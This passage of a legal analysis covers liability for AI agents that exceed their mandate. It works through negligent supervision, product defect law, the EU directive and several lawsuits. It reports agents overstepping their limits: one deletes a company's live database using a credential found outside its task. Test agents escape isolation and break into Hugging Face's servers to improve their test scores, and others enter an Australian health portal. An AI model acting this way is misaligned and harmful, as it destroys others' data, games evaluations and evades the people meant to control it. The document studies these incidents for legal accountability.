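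In some states, a victim can bring a claim of negligent training or supervision against an employer only if the employee acted outside the scope of employment, as in a frolic. *Win for Employers* (Cagan, 2025) reports a Florida appeal ruling to this effect. A deployer that argued "frolic" in Florida would therefore expose itself to a claim over how it chose and supervised the agent.

Section 7.05 was written for human agents, but its older counterpart fits software quite well. Arizona's version, quoted in AZ Common Law Causes of Action's *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (2011), covers improper or ambiguous orders and the use of improper "persons or instrumentalities" in work that puts others at risk. A court can apply that rule to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent is a person or an instrument.

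The victim must show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care. For employees, California's standard jury instruction (Justia, *CACI No. 426. Negligent Hiring, Supervision, or Retention of Employee*) requires proof that the employer knew or should have known of the particular risk. For an AI agent, a developer's published warning or an earlier incident in the deployer's logs would be strong evidence of what the deployer should have known.

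Supervision is the hardest part to judge. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring may not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Reading the log every morning is fairly close supervision of a clerk, but a manager who does the same with an AI agent learns what it did overnight too late to stop it. Reasonable supervision of a fast agent probably means software that stops it automatically, or a rule that someone must approve certain steps before it takes them.

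### The result in case B

In case B, the agent's break-in is probably not a frolic under section 7.07, because the agent was still looking for prices to help the wholesaler buy stock. Yao's second question leads to the same answer, because a chain of steps connects the break-in to the task. The break-in doesn't become a frolic just because the agent had no permission and didn't ask for confirmation. Yao would probably still release the wholesaler, under the comparison with independent contractors, unless the wholesaler controlled or approved the agent's method.

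The wholesaler might try to separate the deletion from the break-in. Suppose the log shows that the agent copied the prices and then deleted the database for no reason connected with buying stock. The deletion on its own looks more like a frolic. The rival would answer that the break-in was part of the job and that the deletion could not have happened without it.

If a court did find a frolic, the rival's recovery would depend on how carefully the wholesaler had set up and supervised the agent. Suppose the wholesaler let a purchasing agent run any command on any system it could reach, ignored the developer's warning that the model might treat silence as permission, and assigned nobody to monitor it. The rival should be able to prove negligence and recover the $1,000,000. Suppose instead that the wholesaler had confined the agent to supplier websites, blocked other connections and installed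 an automatic stop, and the agent got past these controls through a flaw that nobody knew about. The wholesaler was probably not negligent, and the rival would bear the whole loss unless it could show that the agent was defective.

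## Product defect: moving the loss to the developer

If a bakery's van hits a cyclist because its brakes fail, the cyclist may be able to sue the van's manufacturer, even though they have no contract. For some faults the manufacturer is strictly liable, meaning the cyclist does not have to show that anyone was careless. For an AI agent, the equivalent defendant is the developer, which can correct a fault for all its customers at once, while a deployer can at best work around it.

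Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that most American states recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a brake line that a worker failed to tighten on one van. The maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent. A design defect affects every van because the design itself is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk, such as brakes that overheat on long descents.

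Manufacturing defects will probably be rare in AI agents, because every customer runs the same model. Any fault in an agent that breaks a spending limit is in the design, because a model's tendency to act differently on different days comes from how the developer built it. A claimant could still argue that the agent departed from its design on that occasion, since the developer meant it to obey. This argument would appeal to claimants because a court that accepted it would not weigh costs against benefits.

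OpenAI's warning that GPT-5.6 could treat anything not prohibited as allowed gives a deployer a reason to restrict the model, but it doesn't protect a stranger whose computer the agent enters. American courts also generally refuse to accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. Most disputes about agents will therefore be about design.

### Weighing one design against another

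The American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law, published in 1998, sets out the usual test for a design defect. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must normally propose the alternative and show that it would have helped. The court then weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness. This test is close to negligence, so "strict liability" is a slightly misleading name for it, although the court judges the product and not the maker's behaviour.

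Some states also let a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either test. If the claimant there shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

For an AI agent, one alternative design is a confirmation step that requires a person to approve any deletion. Another is narrower default permissions, which let a newly installed agent read the files for its task but not change them or open anything else. A third is a spending cap that the agent cannot change. The agent can ignore the wholesaler's $5,000 limit if it appears only in the agent's instructions, but a payment system that enforces the limit will reject a $50,000 payment whatever the agent does.

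A rough calculation shows how the weighing might go. Suppose a coding agent's customers use it for a million deletions a year, and one in 100,000 is a serious mistake that costs $50,000. The ten mistakes cost $500,000 in total. Having a person confirm each deletion takes ten seconds, which at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents, or $167,000 a year. If people catch eight of the ten mistakes, the confirmation step prevents $400,000 in losses, more than twice what it costs.

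If the developer required confirmation for all of the agent's roughly fifty million actions a year, the cost would rise to more than $8 million, and people would soon start approving requests without reading them. A claimant therefore does better to propose requiring confirmation only for irreversible steps.

### Is leaving the mandate a defect in itself?

A claimant may want to avoid this weighing by arguing that the agent was defective simply because it exceeded its mandate. Deployers buy agents to carry out tasks unsupervised, and an agent that exceeds its limits has failed to do what it was sold to do. Courts sometimes infer a defect without proof of which part was faulty, when the failure is of a kind that ordinarily happens only because of a defect. If the steering of a new car locks on a straight road, the driver may not need an engineer to explain why. A purchasing agent that spends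 ten times its limit could seem to be a similar case.

Developers would answer that an agent is useful because it fills gaps in its instructions, and that it will inevitably fill some of them wrongly, as purchasing clerks do. Only software with no discretion, such as an online order form, is certain to stay within its mandate. American law has long accepted that some products cannot be made completely safe. The older Restatement's example was the rabies vaccine, which sometimes caused serious harm but protected people from a fatal disease. The vaccine was not defective if the maker prepared it properly and gave proper warnings.

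The vaccine comparison makes AI agents seem more necessary than they are. A patient bitten by a rabid dog had no other treatment, while a wholesaler without an AI purchasing agent can employ a clerk. But the developers are right that not every departure from the mandate is a defect. If it were, they would be liable for any error, however carefully they had designed the product.

The argument that the agent "failed at what it was sold to do" also mixes two kinds of failure. If a heater doesn't heat, the buyer can complain under the contract of sale. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers only unsafe products, such as a heater that catches fire, because it defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect. An agent that exceeds its mandate by buying the wrong goods resembles the heater that doesn't heat, while one that does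 so by wiping a stranger's computer resembles the heater that catches fire.

It seems better to treat an agent's departure from its mandate as evidence of a defect, and then examine what barriers stood between the error and the harm. A developer may be unable to stop a model from ever misjudging a situation, but it usually has some control over how much damage a misjudgement can do. This approach also spares the claimant from explaining why the model acted as it did, which may be impossible. The claimant still has to show that the missing barrier would have worked, and some of OpenAI's agents have got around barriers.

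### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the AI Incident Database confirms the date.

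The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. When it found mismatched login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

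The token belonged to PocketOS, which had created it to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. With a single command that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume, so the command deleted them too, and the newest copy the company could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

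Crane wrote roughly 30 hours after the deletion, before the outcome was clear. A few days later, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The lasting harm was therefore disruption and extra work, not the permanent data loss Crane had feared.

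Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed narrower tokens, including one confined to a single project and environment, but conceded that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works but, apart from a system meant for outside apps, do not seem to limit what it can do there. PocketOS could probably have had a token that worked only in staging, but not one that could only manage web addresses.

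Each of the four companies could have done something to prevent the loss. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and kept a recent backup with another company. Cursor could have blocked the command or asked for approval. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. Anthropic could have trained its model to stop and ask when credentials fail, though training only makes such errors less likely.

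Railway could have delayed the deletion, and a claimant would have unusually good evidence that this was a reasonable alternative design. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab had described the software behind that delay in a separate technical post. A deletion by direct command, which the agent used, took effect at once. After the incident Railway extended the delay to direct commands, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* treated Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some culpability. American federal courts do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of a defect, but a claimant could rely on the website delay, which existed before the accident.

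Railway would answer that automated systems had long depended on direct commands taking effect immediately, and that its documentation warned that this command deleted a volume permanently. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee quoted that warning to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. That earlier loss weakens the defence because it shows that customers or their software were already making this mistake.

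Cursor could point to its written rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply, although any sensible engineer would have understood its purpose. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access.

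The incident also complicates moving the loss to "the developer". Cursor built the agent and Anthropic built the model, but the clearest alternative design was one for Railway to adopt, and Railway built neither. PocketOS could consider a contract claim against its suppliers, subject to any liability caps in their terms. Its product liability claim would depend on where it sued.

### The European directive

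The new directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May. Agents already on sale stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification makes them new products. A software update or the system's own learning can count as such a modification.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or rents it over the internet, and its preamble classes AI developers as manufacturers. The company that trained the model can be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the company that built the agent, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds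 it into a commercial agent is responsible for its defects.

A deployer also becomes a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's agent without the original maker's involvement and then puts it into service. Retraining an agent's model for a different and riskier job might count as a substantial modification, though giving the agent a list of approved suppliers would hardly do so.

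The directive deals more firmly with unpredictable behaviour than the law of frolic and detour does. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer keeps control for as long as it can update the agent. If the agent is defective because it obeys instructions planted by a stranger, the stranger's part in the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim.

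A developer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence might cover a kind of failure nobody had seen before, but it would not help a developer whose own safety report described the behaviour.

The rules on evidence help a victim who has no access to the agent's logs. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The preamble's example of such a malfunction is a glass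 bottle that explodes. Deleting a live database to fix a login problem seems similarly obvious, but picking an overpriced supplier does not.

Even with the documents, a claimant may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. The court must then presume a defect, or a causal link, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

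The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes data used even partly for work, a restriction the preamble justifies as a way to avoid too many lawsuits. The directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from one of the listed kinds of damage.

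If PocketOS and the rental firms had been in the EU, they could not have claimed under the directive. A tourist who paid more for a car elsewhere could not have claimed either, because the loss would have been only economic. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a professor who also lost a year of lecture notes. A European professor would be a natural person with destroyed data, but could not claim because the data was for work. If the same agent had deleted family photographs, the professor could claim unless a free backup existed. The directive covers AI agents thoroughly as products but excludes most of the losses they are likely to cause at work. Claims under national contract and negligence law remain available.

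Member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so with less than four months left. Twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, though the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

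The national versions will differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording on when proof counts as too difficult, which could help claimants obtain a presumption.

### Product or service in American law

American product liability developed around physical goods, and courts do not usually apply it to services or ideas. An AI company can therefore argue that it sells no product. Character Technologies did so in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

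In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product claims proceed. As Rinkerman recounts, she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in it. A Florida court had earlier treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in a claim by a person hit by a Lyft driver. In another case, a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

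Conway's distinction between a product's design and the ideas it expresses should suit claims about AI agents better than it suited *Garcia*. A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words when the words did the harm. When an agent deletes a disk, the harm comes from a command rather than from any ideas in it.

She also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in integrating its models. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that supplies the model for an agent could be liable along with the company that sells the agent. But she ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so there was no trial and no appeal decision on the point.

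The next large group of cases is in California, where Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI on 3 February 2026 under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Lawyers for several of the families allege in their petition that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependency through features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and a habit of affirming whatever users felt. They blame the design because, like the mother in *Garcia*, they need to show that the harm came from the product and not just from its words.

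The order deals with where and how the cases will proceed, and OpenAI supported coordinating them. Despite its title, the order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The lawyers acknowledged "a paucity of appellate authority" in the field. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would classify AI systems as products.

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in a Florida federal court in May 2026, is closer to case B because the victim was a bystander. He was killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University that the gunman allegedly planned with help from ChatGPT. The complaint includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, and cites OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product. American courts have long allowed bystanders to sue over defective cars, so the lack of a contract should not bar the claim.

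All these cases concern death or psychological harm, but an agent that acts beyond its mandate more often causes financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial losses or for damage to the defective product itself. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty ship turbines had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court held that the companies that had chartered the ships could rely only on their contract rights. The reasoning is that a buyer who wants protection against a disappointing product can bargain for a warranty.

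### What the wholesaler and the rival could recover

In case A, the wholesaler would like the developer to cover the $15,000 it loses if it has to honour the deal and resell the goods. It could easily propose an alternative design, since a payment system that refused orders above $5,000 would have stopped the purchase at almost no cost. But the loss is purely financial, so the economic loss rule bars the claim in most American states. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, and would not protect a company anyway. The wholesaler can therefore rely only on its contract with the developer. If the seller cannot enforce the order, its lost profit is also a purely financial loss, which it cannot recover under product liability law either.

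In case B the rival has lost $1,000,000 of data. It had no chance to bargain for a warranty, so the usual justification for the economic loss rule does not apply. The rival would still have to persuade an American court that the agent is a product and that the data is property, and courts disagree on the second point. If it succeeds on both, it has a reasonable design claim, because the developer could have shipped the agent with access to approved websites only, or made it stop when a system refused it entry. The developer would reply that the wholesaler had switched on unrestricted access. That reply is weak if unrestricted access was the default, and much stronger if the wholesaler had to override a clear safeguard to get it.

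Under the directive the rival recovers nothing, because it is a company and used the data for business. It would have to rely on national negligence law instead. If the database also held private photographs belonging to the rival's customers, those customers could claim under the directive for their own losses.

Case B is hardest when the agent got past a careful wholesaler's controls through a flaw that nobody knew about. If the court won't treat the wholesaler as an employer, a claim against the developer may be the rival's only way to recover its loss. But the American test for defective design covers only foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. If no developer at the time knew how to build controls that would have stopped the agent, its design was not defective, and the rival bears the $1,000,000 loss itself.

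## The Hugging Face lawsuits and the defence that the AI acted alone

The real event closest to case B is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the first lawsuit alleges that the agents broke in to get data that would help them score better on the tests.

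Published accounts give different figures, mostly because they count different things. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites METR's finding that 1,200 agents that should have been isolated managed to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions only "hundreds" of agents and says the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's report says that one stage took under 13 hours, and the agents had first reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack.

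Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI had released the model. A coalition of state attorneys general says it had, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. ITPro reports that the models were still in training and not intended for the public. If ITPro is right, product liability is a poor fit, because it generally covers products that a maker has sold or otherwise distributed.

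OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing the first lawsuit, reports that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. What OpenAI knew that week matters because hacking laws generally punish people for breaking into computers knowingly, not for being careless.

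Hugging Face found out about its breach quickly, but the Australian government did not hear until September that an OpenAI agent had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A victim that doesn't know about a breach can't close the security gap, preserve its own records or sue.

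### What section 1714.46 takes away

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred OpenAI from arguing that it did not hack anyone because the agents acted alone. Press reports often called the agents "rogue", which comes close to that argument.

The section applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. This covers the company that trained the model, a company that retrained it for a new purpose, and the deployer. None of them may argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

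Other defences remain, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Suppose the rival in case B sues the wholesaler in California for negligence. The wholesaler can't deny responsibility for the break-in by saying that the agent made its own decision. It can still argue that a disk failure had destroyed the data the day before, that nobody could have foreseen a purchasing agent deleting a database, or that the developer was to blame for switching on unrestricted access by default.

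Blaming the developer would not necessarily reduce what the rival can collect from the wholesaler. California generally makes wrongdoers jointly liable for economic losses. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the wholesaler, the rival could still recover the full $1,000,000 from the wholesaler, which would then have to seek $600,000 from the developer.

Section 1714.46 does not itself create liability. The rival still has to prove that the wholesaler was careless, or find another rule that makes the wholesaler liable. A careful wholesaler could defeat the negligence claim without mentioning the agent's autonomy.

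The forbidden defence is also hard to distinguish from the permitted ones, because "the agent acted on its own" and "we could not have predicted what the agent would do" may rest on the same evidence. If a court accepted the second argument whenever the precise act was surprising, the section would have little effect. A court would do better to ask, as in *Bushey*, whether the general type of behaviour was foreseeable.

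It is less clear how the section affects an argument based on frolic and detour. The claimant normally has to prove scope of employment, so a deployer could say that it is not raising a defence at all. The opposing argument is that "the agent left its job" is just an older way of making the argument the section forbids. The opposing argument is stronger, at least where the deployer's only evidence of a frolic is that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

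Few courts would have accepted autonomy alone as a defence, even without the section. In 2024, the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* dismissed a similar argument without needing a statute. The section saves claimants the cost of fighting the point and stops defendants from asking a jury to blame the software.

### LASST v OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

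LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. Among other things, the Act forbids knowingly and without permission accessing a computer system or causing one to be accessed. LASST cites section 1714.46 to rule out the defence that the agents did the hacking, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. This makes the case simpler than case B, where the wholesaler and the developer can blame each other.

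Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue for damages. LASST did not own or lease any of the computers involved, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead. That law lets a private claimant challenge a business practice that breaks another law, but only if the claimant has lost money or property because of the practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack.

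The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where a doctors' association had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy on referring patients. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about dangerous AI is LASST's normal work, and that LASST would have spent the same resources on similar work without the attack.

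The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to have believed that a fact was highly probable and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If a California court used a similar test, LASST's best evidence would be that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, and resumed testing two days after taking the compromised system offline. This suggests that OpenAI knew its agents could misbehave, but it does not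 show that anyone avoided finding out whether they were about to attack another company. Missed warnings look more like carelessness, which is not enough under section 502.

The allegation about the agents' own knowledge has more striking evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the complaint, some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If employees had written those words while breaking into a competitor's servers, a court would readily find that they knew what they were doing, and would then consider whether to attribute their knowledge to the company. No court has decided whether text produced by a model can count as knowledge in the same way. Section 1714.46 doesn't help LASST here, because it removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove every part of the offence.

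LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, but not damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. The proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. This wording might not have covered the attack, because OpenAI says it did not know about it while it was happening. But if OpenAI ignored signs of another escape after an injunction, it would find it much harder to claim ignorance and would risk punishment for contempt of court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

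OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit". There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's case. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, which he attributed to "structural reasons". Hugging Face could itself sue for compensation under section 502. Unless it sues or settles, it bears its own losses, whatever the outcome of LASST's case.

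### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November 2026. He alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with health, safety or the use of property that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Factory fumes are the traditional example. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers everyone with an internet-connected computer by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says talk of rogue AI distracts from OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than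 80 times during testing.

In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was hazardous. The state had to prove that the companies knew about the danger, but not that they knew which children the paint would poison. Bonta could similarly try to show that OpenAI knew its testing was dangerous, without showing that it knew whose servers the agents would enter.

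Courts elsewhere have been more reluctant. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want nuisance to become a general remedy for harmful products. OpenAI can also argue that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so there is no continuing nuisance for a court to stop. Bonta would point to the other incidents and the possibility that there are more. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

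In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while breaking its own policies. If those promises were misleading, it makes no difference whether the agents acted autonomously, because people at OpenAI made the promises.

The state wants an injunction, an order to stop the nuisance, the profits from the alleged practices and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face. Their total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and on that basis a million misled users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

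OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. His complaint has some force as a point about fairness, but it is risky as a legal argument, because if every major lab knew that agents could escape, it is hard to maintain that OpenAI could not have foreseen it. Neither this suit nor LASST's appears to have led to a ruling by early December.

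A few days earlier, four non-profits had sued a wider group of companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. LASST's founder is among the lawyers. The complaint lists incidents including the entry into the Australian health database and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

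### Whose access it is

Outside California, an American victim would probably look first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and allows some victims to sue. *Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first case in which a federal appeal court applied it to AI agents.

The district court granted Amazon its preliminary injunction in March 2026. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity, through the shopping assistant in its web browser, had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* On that reasoning, an agent can do exactly what its user asked and still access a website without authorisation, because the user's mandate is separate from the website's permission.

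The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, vacated that injunction on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They thought Amazon's claim under section 502 was unlikely to succeed either.

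In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) had already called the district court's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to agents. But the appeal court's decision may be narrower than its supporters would like. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the judges limited it to the facts before them and sent the case back to the district court.

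Amazon can still ban customers' agents in its terms and close the accounts of customers who ignore the ban, because the Ninth Circuit did not hold that a website has to admit them. An agent's mandate from its user remains separate from the website's permission, but the decision moves the risk of lacking that permission from the developer towards the user, who in business will usually be the deployer.

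The reasoning also depends on whose computer makes the connection. Many business agents run entirely on the developer's servers and connect to websites from there. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit closely might then decide that the developer accesses the website, even if the deployer gave the same instructions. That seems a poor basis for assigning responsibility, since a developer could change the answer by moving part of its software onto the customer's machine.

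OpenAI cannot use the decision as Perplexity did, because no customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. LASST could cite it to argue that if an agent is a tool and its user is the one who accesses a computer, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. OpenAI would reply that Amazon's customers had asked the assistant to do specific things on Amazon, whereas no OpenAI employee had asked the agents to do anything to Hugging Face. Either way, the state court is free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit's reading of section 502.

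### Whose intention it is

Under the federal Act, prosecutors and victims who sue for compensation generally have to prove both who accessed the computer and that the person did so intentionally. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and Australia's federal Criminal Code have similar requirements. Without an intent requirement, someone who mistyped a web address and landed on a private page could be guilty of a crime.

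A company normally has an intention because one of its people has it. When a human buyer breaks into a rival's system, the buyer intends the break-in, and the law can often attribute that intention to the employer. In case B the agent broke in, but the law does not recognise it as having intentions, and nobody working at the wholesaler wanted to enter the rival's system or knew that the agent was doing so. The rival therefore probably loses its federal hacking claim, even if the court accepts that the wholesaler accessed the computer.

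Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, contrasts this warning with the Trump administration's position that existing liability law is a better way to keep AI safe than new rules. If Weil is right, the administration is relying on lawsuits that victims may not be able to win.

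He is probably right about a careful deployer but too pessimistic about a careless one. The rival could still sue a careless wholesaler for negligence, which does not require an intention to break in. But the older torts that protect property, such as trespass to goods, generally require an intentional act, so the gap in liability extends beyond the hacking statutes. Against a careful deployer, the rival may be left with only respondeat superior, which American courts have yet to extend to software.

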